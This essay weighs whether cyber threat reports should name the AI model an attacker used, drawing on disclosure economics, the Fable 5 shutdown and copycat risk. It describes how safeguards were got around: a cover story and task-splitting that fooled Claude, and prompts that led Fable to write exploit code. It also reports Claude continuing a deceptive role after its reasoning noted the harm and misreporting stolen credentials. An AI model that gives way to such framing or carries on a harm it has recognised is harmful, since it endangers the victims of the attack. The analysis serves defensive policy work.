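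*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models a similar problem with dangerous products. Companies investigate their products more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad results to themselves. A duty to disclose gives consumers more of what companies know, but it also leads companies to investigate less. An earlier version of the paper reaches the same result for companies that are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, the difference disappears, because silence no longer saves it any money. Complete outside naming (*o* = 1) would work in much the same way, because it reduces the penalty for candour to zero.

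Citing evidence from cyber insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that companies bury forensic findings after ordinary cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. An AI company's lawyers could easily reason the same way about a draft threat report.

The real value of *o* is probably low. Miessler's site has 119 entries that name a model. Not all of them are outside reports about Claude, but even if they were, there would be only one for every seven banned accounts in Anthropic's one-year study. This rough comparison suggests a value much closer to 0.1 than to 0.5.

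A case may harm a provider more if outsiders expose it, because the public may suspect a cover-up. But if *o*, the chance of such exposure, is 0.1, staying silent would still harm the provider less on average unless an exposed case did more than ten times as much harm as one the provider had published itself.

*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to disclose their hygiene grades, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. In theory, the share should have been higher, because customers could assume the worst about any company that stays silent, which would push all but the worst to publish.

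The model leaves out the benefits of publishing, such as credibility with security professionals and the chance to explain a case before somebody else does. It assumes every case harms the provider equally, although an attack on a hospital would attract much more attention than a scam email. It also keeps the number of cases fixed when monitoring gets worse, although real attackers would carry on if nobody closed their accounts. Perhaps most importantly, it treats *o* as independent of what the provider does. Outside investigators sometimes need the provider's help, as Unit 42 did with Codex, so a provider that stops cooperating may lower *o* as well as *d*.

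### What publicity did in other fields

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared how quickly software makers fixed public flaws and flaws disclosed only to the maker, and concluded that public disclosure speeds up fixes. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses their data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, makers took longer to fix the public flaws. The blogger suggests that this is because researchers tend to report severe flaws privately and makers fix severe flaws first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger estimates that makers take about 35% longer to fix privately reported flaws: about 90% longer for minor flaws and 13% longer for severe ones.

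This estimate appears to have the wrong sign. The author used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which makers release fixes, so a positive coefficient means an earlier fix. Severity has a positive coefficient in the published results, which makes sense if makers fix severe flaws first. Private reporting also has a positive coefficient, so the 35% figure seems to mean that makers fixed privately reported flaws faster on average. But the effect reverses for flaws from 2003, and the model explains little of the variation, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes the original finding.

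Google Project Zero's record is more encouraging, since makers fixed most of the flaws it reported by its deadline. But there is no comparison group, and Project Zero publishes the technical details of the flaws as well as the makers' names.

The best evidence for naming comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties for breaking safety rules were above a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) treats the publicity as almost randomly assigned. After a press release, other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries, an improvement that would otherwise have taken OSHA 210 extra inspections. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020),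 violations fell by 73% at other companies within about three miles of the one named.

However, workplaces improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave workers more leverage and employers acted to avoid a costly response from them. Nobody has that kind of leverage over an AI provider after an attack, because the victims don't work for it and often aren't its customers. Naming an AI provider may therefore have a much weaker effect than naming an employer, unless a court or regulator takes up the case.

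*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) studied the effect of publicly naming AI products in an audit. The earlier audit, Gender Shades, had reported that facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. All three companies released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The study also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

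Naming probably helped, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos it is hard to tell how much the named companies would have improved anyway. They also had a clear target, because anyone could rerun the test and see whether the error rate had fallen. Threat reports rarely give providers a measurable target. Anthropic's customers who read only that an attacker used Claude can't tell how often Claude refused, or what would count as an improvement.

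Data breach laws, which require companies to tell people when their data has been lost, have had modest effects. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used US data from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A later study by Aniket Kesari, summarised in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, found that basic disclosure requirements had small effects, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4%.

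Some of this benefit may come from people protecting their accounts after a warning rather than from companies improving their security. Knowing which AI model was used does little to help victims protect themselves, as the FortiGate case showed.

Public rating schemes show how easily researchers can credit publicity with an improvement that had another cause. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, and Jin and Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used data covering a longer period and found that the state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was already falling. Jin and Leslie's method also found the same apparent effect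 in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Anyone who measures the effect of naming AI providers could make a similar mistake. If misuse of a model falls after a report names it, the provider may have improved its safeguards, or attackers may have moved to a different model.

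### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Both models were offline for everyone three days later.

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on Thursday 11 June. Other companies also contacted officials. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly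 triggered the government crackdown* reports at least five companies besides Amazon, while GeekWire reports at least five including Amazon, although both cite Axios.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The Decoder reports that the order arrived at 5:20 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off.

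The two sides disagree about what led to this. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Amodei had argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

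Anthropic lost the use of its newest public model for almost three weeks because it was singled out. The danger of Amazon's finding may not explain why this happened only to Anthropic. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit.

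Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outside experts also doubted that the finding was serious. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, considered it "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. But an administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

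In response to the pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier to check requests to Fable. It now stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. A provider under this much pressure has good reason to block the exact technique that worries officials, as much to avoid criticism as to stop attackers. This is true even if attackers can get the same help from weaker models and the block inconveniences honest users.

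Anthropic's other commitments may prove more useful. It promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks and set up a programme for researchers to submit them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on that criterion.

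The shutdown followed a test, not an attack. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass, but it was unclear what evidence the government had. Amazon also took its findings to officials instead of publishing a threat report. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a report names the AI system used in a real attack.

It is better evidence about the incentive to stay silent. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that expects to have to take its best model offline because of a single finding has a strong reason not to disclose it.

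Amazon reported Fable to the government even though it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by June. That makes its stake in the company a less likely reason for leaving Claude's name out of its FortiGate post four months earlier.

### Looking for safeguards that changed after a report

It is hard to find a documented case in which an outside report on a real attack led a provider to change its safeguards. The published accounts of the FortiGate break-ins and the South Korean bank attacks describe no such change. In Unit 42's case, OpenAI had acted before the investigators contacted it. Anthropic says it improved its safeguards after the cases in its September report, but those cases came from its own investigations, and its summary doesn't specify what it changed.

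The closest cases do not match the argument well. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI, and Allmendinger and colleagues count this among the changes that followed pressure from the press, courts or regulators, but the case did not involve a break-in. The developer of ARTEX responded directly to being named by ending public releases of the tool. That may keep it from some new attackers, but it also makes the tool harder for defenders to study and does nothing about copies already in circulation.

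The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that naming doesn't work. Few outside reports name a model, and a provider that tightened its safeguards because of one would have little reason to announce it, since attackers would read the announcement too. If reports gave the exact version and described which requests had succeeded, outsiders could test for a change by trying similar requests on the next version, much as Raji and Buolamwini retested the facial analysis products.

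## Whether naming is fair to the provider

A provider could accept that publicity leads to better safeguards and still object to being named. It might complain that naming it puts the blame for one user's actions on a general-purpose tool, that published counts make the company that discloses the most look the worst, or that the report's author has a commercial interest in the story.

### Blame for what a user did

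Few people would blame a carmaker because a bank robber escaped in one of its cars. An AI provider may deserve more blame for an attack that used its system, depending on whether it could foresee the misuse, how much control it had and whether it took reasonable precautions.

The fact that a provider could foresee misuse proves little by itself, because every large provider knows that some users will try to break into computers. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar basis for liability in a copyright case in March 2026. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that knowing about the infringement was not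 enough, and that Cox would have been liable only if it had encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. A company that sells a coding assistant to programmers does not encourage hacking or tailor its product to it.

The Cox ruling covers only copyright, and two justices thought it limited liability too much. An AI provider also has more control than Cox, which only connected its customers to the internet. The provider of a hosted model receives every request and runs the model that answers it. A separate copyright rule makes people liable if they can supervise an infringer and profit directly from the infringement. Courts have applied it to owners of entertainment venues. Cox was not liable under that rule because it charged a flat monthly fee. An AI company that charges by use earns more the longer an attack runs, although the amounts are probably trivial to it.

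California is suing OpenAI, whose experimental models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state argues OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI was running these models itself, so it had far more control than a provider whose customer uses its model to attack somebody. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). If that is true, it is a reason to name the other labs too.

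Precautions are the hardest of these to judge from outside. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long, and banned accounts over the next ten days. Its safeguards worked late, but outsiders can't tell how late because Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began.

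Two companies can also bear different shares of responsibility for the same scheme. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio also hired real people, and a smaller model from another company suggested short replies for them and checked photos and voices. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. But Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and in a few sampled cases its reasoning mentioned the harm but it continued. Anthropic therefore had some chance to notice the scheme. The other company probably had less, because its model had a more limited role.

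An author can name the system without deciding who was at fault, because "The attacker used Claude" is true or false either way. Readers will often infer blame anyway. In *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test to Trick It*, Tangermann took Anthropic's own account of the espionage campaign as evidence of "glaring holes in AI companies' guardrails". That conclusion may be fair, but authors can help readers judge it by including what they know about the safeguards, even if they know only that the logs don't show whether Claude refused any requests.

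*Cybercrime in the age of AI*, from the security software company ThreatDown, shows how difficult neutral wording can be. It includes a chart of 11 legitimate companies "unwittingly powering criminal AI services", which are four websites that sell AI tools to criminals, including WormGPT. The companies include Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Google Cloud, the web services company Cloudflare and a payment processor. In June 2026, ThreatDown examined each site's code, its domain records and the security settings it sends to browsers, which can list the outside services a page may contact.

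The chart is fair in some ways. ThreatDown named every supplier it found instead of singling one out, described its evidence and used the word "unwittingly" to avoid accusing them. But the evidence doesn't support the word "powering". A site's code can contain the address of Anthropic's service even if Claude has never answered a criminal's request, and ThreatDown writes that some products in this market take the customer's money and deliver nothing. "Unwittingly" is also a guess, since a website's code can't show what a supplier knew. The chart puts a company that processes payments beside companies whose models may have written malware, and ThreatDown printed no replies from any of them. A fairer version would have stated that the sites' code refers to these services, explained what each company supplies and included the companies' replies.

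### Counts that mislead

Suppose provider A finds 100 cases of misuse in a year and publishes 50% of them, while provider B finds 300 and publishes 5%. The public sees 50 cases for A and 15 for B, so A looks more than three times as bad, although B found three times as many cases. The published comparison is off by a factor of ten, the ratio of the two publication rates.

Differences in the number of users can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A has 10 million users and B has 60 million.

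| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 100 | 300 |
| Cases published | 50 | 15 |
| Users | 10 million | 60 million |
| Published cases per million users | 5 | 0.25 |
| All cases per million users | 10 | 5 |

A actually has twice as much misuse per user as B, but 20 times as much in the published figures, so dividing by users doesn't remove the distortion from selective publishing. The right comparison also depends on the question. B's 300 cases probably do more total harm than A's 100, but judging which company is better at stopping attackers requires a rate.

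The number of incidents per user is a poor measure of a provider's safeguards, because a company with a popular coding tool may attract more than its share of attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that 80% of the attackers in its study of 832 banned accounts had misused Claude Code. The share of misuse attempts that succeed would be a better measure. If attackers succeeded in 100 of 400 attempts to misuse A and 300 of 3,000 attempts to misuse B, A's safeguards failed 25% of the time and B's failed 10% of the time. Providers could only estimate the number of attempts, since they don't recognise all of them.

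A provider that improves its monitoring can easily look worse in its next report, even if nobody compares it with a rival. In Guru and colleagues' data, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

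Companies would also have to count the same thing. Anthropic's November 2025 report covers one campaign, about 30 targets and "a handful" of confirmed break-ins, so a reader could count it as 1 case, 30 cases or about 5. Counting accounts wouldn't solve the problem, because a single operation could use thousands. Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used two main pools of accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and that one pool alone contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts.

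The maker of an open-weight model can honestly report no cases of misuse, since it has no telemetry from downloaded copies. ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which suggest that somebody has removed their safeguards. People downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Many of these users are probably just curious rather than planning attacks, but a great deal of AI use clearly happens where no provider can count it. A ranking by reported misuse would make these models look the safest.

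To make the counts comparable, each provider would have to publish how many cases it found, over what period, how it defined a case and how it searched. It should also publish the number of active accounts and, if possible, an estimate of the attempts it blocked. Anthropic came fairly close to this in one area. Its September 2026 report described a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report gives the period, the population and a total that includes the harmless cases, but not the number of accounts searched.

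A firm that investigates break-ins could avoid the publication problem by recording the AI system used in every case it handled in a year, including local models, and noting when it couldn't identify the system. Its clients wouldn't be typical of all victims, but the count wouldn't depend on how open each provider chose to be. Until somebody produces such figures, a journalist can fairly write that Anthropic has disclosed more cases than another company, but not that attackers misuse Claude more.

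### Authors with something to sell

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all publish threat research while selling AI services. Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. Amazon's interests are especially mixed. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*, Amazon has invested about $2 billion more in OpenAI than in Anthropic, and its own Nova models compete with Claude. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Damage to Claude's reputation would therefore hurt Amazon as an investor and supplier, but might help it as a competitor. It is hard to predict from these interests whether Amazon would want to name Claude or leave the providers out, as it did in its FortiGate report.

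Security firms have a commercial interest in making attacks sound frequent and new. ThreatDown warns readers that they have "six months to prepare", reports that its own product caught malware that almost no other product detected, and recommends the kind of round-the-clock monitoring that security companies sell. This interest doesn't make ThreatDown's findings wrong, and it gives the firm little reason to favour one AI provider over another.

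Commercial interests can also affect academic work. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that security experts ridiculed the claim and that MIT's business school withdrew the paper. The security company Safe Security employed two of the four authors. According to Techzine, the company was also funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board. The title page listed the authors' employers, so readers could see part of the conflict, but this disclosure did not make up for the lack of evidence, which was what the experts criticized.

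### Anthropic's November 2025 report

Critics of Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign thought the company was acting in its own interests, even though a company that names its own model in a threat report appears to be acting against them.

Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. Their targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers built a framework in which several copies of Claude Code scanned networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated in its summary post that people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It described the case as probably the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

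CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes two critics who wanted more evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but still wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. A consultant quoted in The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt".

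Parts of Anthropic's report read like advertising. Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively, and advised security teams to experiment with AI. A mistake in the summary post also made Claude sound more formidable than it was, by giving its peak speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower.

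But Anthropic would hardly have included the rest of the report in a pure advertisement. It disclosed that a simple cover story had fooled Claude, and that Claude had claimed to have passwords that didn't work and had presented public information as important discoveries. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, and that this was the hardest part. He also said Anthropic had privately shared indicators of compromise with organisations it has information-sharing agreements with. This only partly answers Beaumont's criticism, because defenders outside those agreements still had no indicators to search for.

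*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the advisory firm Forrester, defends reports of this kind. It concedes that they are marketing, meant to show that the company detected and stopped the attack. But it argues that security teams should read them anyway, because only the providers can see this activity and because each report puts pressure on other providers to disclose. Forrester is mostly right that only providers can see it. Talos and CrowdStrike learned a lot from files that attackers had left behind, but only because those attackers were careless. Forrester also advises security chiefs to use the reports to argue for bigger budgets, so they, like AI companies, can benefit from an alarming story.

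Anthropic has since published some of the missing details. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues disclosed that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. This supports Beaumont's view that the techniques were ordinary, although Guru and colleagues argue that the way the attackers got Claude to chain them together was new. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several groups and, according to WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts. Easterly had asked for prompts and code samples ten months earlier.

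The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the September report, too, "cannot be verified". That is still true of the telemetry. An indicator can help a defender find out whether GTG-20006 attacked their network, but not whether Claude did 80% of the work or 40%.

The charge of advertising is partly right, but it's a poor argument for leaving out the model's name. Beaumont and Easterly wanted more evidence alongside the name, and replacing the name with "an AI coding tool" would have given them even less.

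### Making reports fairer

A threat report should disclose the author's investments in AI companies, any competing products, and whether the author sells the defences it recommends. For Amazon, this would take one or two sentences. Disclosure does not make up for weak evidence, as the MIT paper showed, but it helps readers see where to be careful.

The most useful remedy is to give the provider a right of reply. The author notifies the provider, as in vulnerability disclosure, and also sends it the passages that discuss it, with enough evidence to check them. The author then publishes the provider's answer or a fair summary. The provider can't veto being named, and if it doesn't respond, the author notes that. An author might reasonably skip this step when the company is a suspect, such as a reseller that may be working with the attackers.

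A right of reply matters most when a competitor writes the report. Google's staff can presumably check a draft about Gemini before anyone outside the company reads it, but Anthropic can check a Google draft about Claude only if Google shares it.

Asking the provider for a reply also reduces legal risk, because a wrongly named company might sue for defamation. In the United States, the company generally must prove that the statement was false, and a prominent company usually must also prove that the author knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, the author usually must prove that the statement was true, although a company must show serious financial loss. In both countries, an author who checked with the provider and described the evidence precisely is in a much better position.

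Precise wording protects the provider too. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, secretly relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. If so, an investigator could have blamed Kimi for something Claude wrote, even with complete logs. A report saying "the attacker sent requests to Moonshot's Kimi service" would have been correct either way.

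Anthropic's correction of the request rate is a decent model for authors who get something wrong. It is dated and puts the wrong figure next to the right one, but it is at the bottom of the page, where few people will see it. If a report has named the wrong provider, the author should put the correction at the top and send it to the outlets that repeated the name. Removing the report, as MIT did with its working paper, makes it harder for readers to find out what was wrong.

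Authors should also treat their own models and their rivals' alike. For instance, a company that publishes an exclusion statement about its own model should also say whether it asked its competitors to check theirs.

Anthropic named some other AI companies in its September 2026 report but not others. In the dating app case, it named Claude but described the model that suggested replies only as "a small non-Anthropic model", though it sent the details to the providers concerned. Elsewhere in the report, it accused Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi of covertly copying Claude. The difference is defensible, because the app studio had misused the other providers' models, whereas Anthropic believes the four Chinese companies did the copying themselves. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* adds that three US agencies made a similar accusation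 against Chinese AI companies that week.

But accusing a company of copying damages it much more than noting that somebody misused its model. These four companies also compete with Anthropic, and much of the evidence is in records that only Anthropic can see. They needed a right of reply more than anyone else in the report, yet CyberScoop's article includes no response from any of them.

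## Whether naming helps other attackers

A provider might also ask investigators to leave its name out for the sake of future victims. If criminals read that a particular AI system worked, some of them may try it too. This copycat argument has four premises:

1. Some attackers don't know which AI systems are useful for attacks.
2. A report that names a system tells them.
3. Some of them then switch to that system, or begin attacking because of it.
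4. The provider can't strengthen its safeguards before they do.

Naming causes this kind of harm only if all four conditions are true. The second is at least plausible, because attackers do read threat reports. Flores, Huq and colleagues point out in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* that leaked chats from the ransomware gang Conti include several discussions of security companies' posts.

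### What attackers already know

The first premise is weak for famous products. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that users of the forums it monitored mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model in 2025. Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek also came up often. Users discussed WormGPT, a model tuned for crime, much less.

These counts reflect how well known the models are more than which ones criminals prefer. CrowdStrike calls the forums criminal on its website, but its report says the users included non-criminals. Some people also call any language model "ChatGPT". Still, anyone who reads these forums sees the names of the leading models all the time.

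CrowdStrike attributes most of the rises in mentions to new releases, opinions about performance and service outages. Grok's largest rise came after it produced racist and antisemitic content. CrowdStrike labels eight events on its chart for the year, and none is a report of an attack, even though that November Anthropic published its widely covered account of the espionage campaign run with Claude Code. A small rise in mentions of Claude could have gone unlabelled, but if threat reports advertised models to criminals, this one should have caused a noticeable rise.

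Forum users also compare models in detail. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, part of a June 2026 report by the security company ReliaQuest, describes whole threads that rank "uncensored" models. Prompts for getting around the safeguards of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate, but ReliaQuest thinks the more lasting preference is shifting to open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These are less capable but predictable, and no provider can cut off a user who runs them locally. One user complained that GPT models had been "unusable for a long time now". Within two weeks of Anthropic releasing Fable 5, another considered it smarter than Opus 4.8 but useless to anyone who couldn't get past its restrictions.

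By contrast, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers whose chat logs Talos recovered used mostly closed models, which only their providers can run. Both samples are skewed. Talos collected logs left behind by applications like Claude Code and Codex, so it would find many users of closed models, while people who complain on forums about refusals are the most likely to recommend alternatives. Even so, attackers clearly know about both kinds of model.

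The first premise is more plausible for little-known products and sellers. ReliaQuest saw a forum user offering accounts from programmes that give vetted security teams freer access to AI models. The price started at $140 and rose to $600. ReliaQuest couldn't verify the offer, but several users had asked where to get such accounts. A threat report that named a working supplier would have helped them.

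Some criminals may not know which model they are using. Rapid7, another security company, found that most criminal AI services repackage commercial or open-weight models. A report that named the model behind such a service could show the service's customers that they can use the model directly.

### The name, the success and the method

A threat report can give other attackers three kinds of information:

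| Information | Example | What another attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The system's name | The attacker used model X. | Something to try |
| The fact that it worked | Model X helped the attacker break into a bank. | A reason to expect that trying will pay off |
| The method | The instructions, tools and settings the attacker used with model X | A way to repeat the attack |

Other attackers can learn from a report that AI helped an attack succeed, even if the report doesn't name the system. Readers of Amazon's FortiGate post learned that ordinary commercial AI services had helped an attacker with limited skills. The names would have revealed only which services the attacker used.

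Naming the AI system can save an attacker some searching. Suppose there are five leading AI products, only one of them will help with a certain attack, and an attacker tries them in random order. The attacker would need three tries on average to find it, but only one if a report had named it. If each of the two failed tries cost the attacker an account at the prices ReliaQuest saw, the name would save $280 to $1,200, which matters to a petty criminal but not to a ransomware gang. The saving would be far smaller with ordinary subscriptions.

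If three of the five products would help, the attacker needs 1.5 tries on average, and knowing the name saves half a try. Talos's finding that safeguards gave little protection "across the board" suggests that this case is closer to the truth. An attacker who already has a working product gains even less, because switching to the named one leads to more harm only if it is better.

By the same reasoning, naming a model is more dangerous when other attackers would struggle to find it themselves. An attacker can't try all of the thousands of supposedly uncensored models that ThreatDown counted. In *Dark AI*, the Russian security firm BI.ZONE reports that none of the most popular uncensored models could produce a ready-to-use attack tool in its tests. An incident report that identified the exact modified copy that had worked in a real attack could save other attackers a long search. The forum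 rankings already narrow the search somewhat, but they are based on users' opinions, not on investigated attacks.

A comparison between products also gives attackers more information than a single name does. A report that model X complied while Y and Z refused saves them from wasting time on Y and Z. But the same breakdown would have made Talos's findings about safeguards more useful to everyone else.

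As AI systems do more of the work in an attack, it becomes harder to name the system without also revealing the method. In the attack that OALABS investigated, the attacker gave Claude vague instructions and Claude filled in most of the missing details. If an attacker has to supply little more than a target, naming the product comes close to giving the method. This is a serious reason to worry that naming helps copycats, and it will get stronger as models improve.

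However, other products soon catch up. Lawfare argues that the same attacker could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 running locally. BI.ZONE's tests suggest that this may overstate what attackers could achieve, at least if they are beginners. Talos also found that novices could build malicious tools with AI but struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers built far more effective ones. Learning which AI system an expert used doesn't give a beginner the expert's skill.

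### Why exploit code is different

Publishing a working method is much riskier than publishing a name. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) covers attacks on flaws with a published proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how to exploit the flaw. From January to June 2026, 88% of the exploitation of such flaws that CrowdStrike observed took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

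In one case, a researcher published code for a Linux flaw on 29 April, the day the flaw became public. CrowdStrike saw widespread use of the exploit the next day. About 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were tests based on the public code, though some testers may have been defenders checking their own systems. Activity linked to Belarus appeared in just over 20 hours.

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes the 88% figure as the share of cases in which attackers picked up the code within 48 hours, whereas CrowdStrike itself calls it a share of exploitation. The figure covers only flaws with public code. Without a comparison group of similar flaws whose code stayed private, it can't show how much the public code sped up the attacks.

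It is still reasonable evidence that attackers quickly use a method somebody gives them. It isn't evidence against naming AI systems, because the name "Claude", unlike exploit code, isn't something an attacker can run.

### Turning reports into code

AI may make it riskier to publish attack methods, even without exploit code, because an attacker can ask a model to turn a written description into a program. Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested this on their own company's research. They gave Claude 4 Opus a published analysis of malware used by Earth Alux, an espionage group, and it wrote code that imitated parts of the malware. The code resembled the original only as far as the analysis had described it, and someone with technical skill would still have had to finish it.

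The experiment shows that this is possible, but not how much it helps. Flores and colleagues described one main example and didn't compare it with what the same people could have built without the analysis. ITPro's headline, *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, goes well beyond the experiment, in which Trend Micro's researchers did the dissecting.

In a real case since then, the French-speaking password thief in Talos's collection used AI to combine public research and demonstration code for a flaw called React2Shell into a working tool. Axios reports that the attacker took credentials and source code from 54 systems, about 0.6% of those scanned.

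In ITPro's *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025), Trend Micro researcher Robert McArdle says security companies should consider publishing less technical detail. He thinks they should warn people about an attack and tell them how to defend themselves, but probably don't always need to explain the low-level code from start to finish. He suspects some of this detail is there to show off the analysis.

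But defenders need much of this detail. Tim Chase of Orca Security, another security company, told Williams that attackers will share information among themselves anyway, so if the industry stopped publishing, "we just blind the good guys". McArdle himself warned that sharing the details privately would create a second class of defenders, because the people who most need the information often have no partnership with a big security company.

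Like the other side, Flores and colleagues want threat reports to continue and think they help defenders more than attackers. They suggest that publishers test how someone could misuse a description before releasing it. For example, a publisher could give the draft to a model, see what it builds, and cut the passages that help the model most and defenders least.

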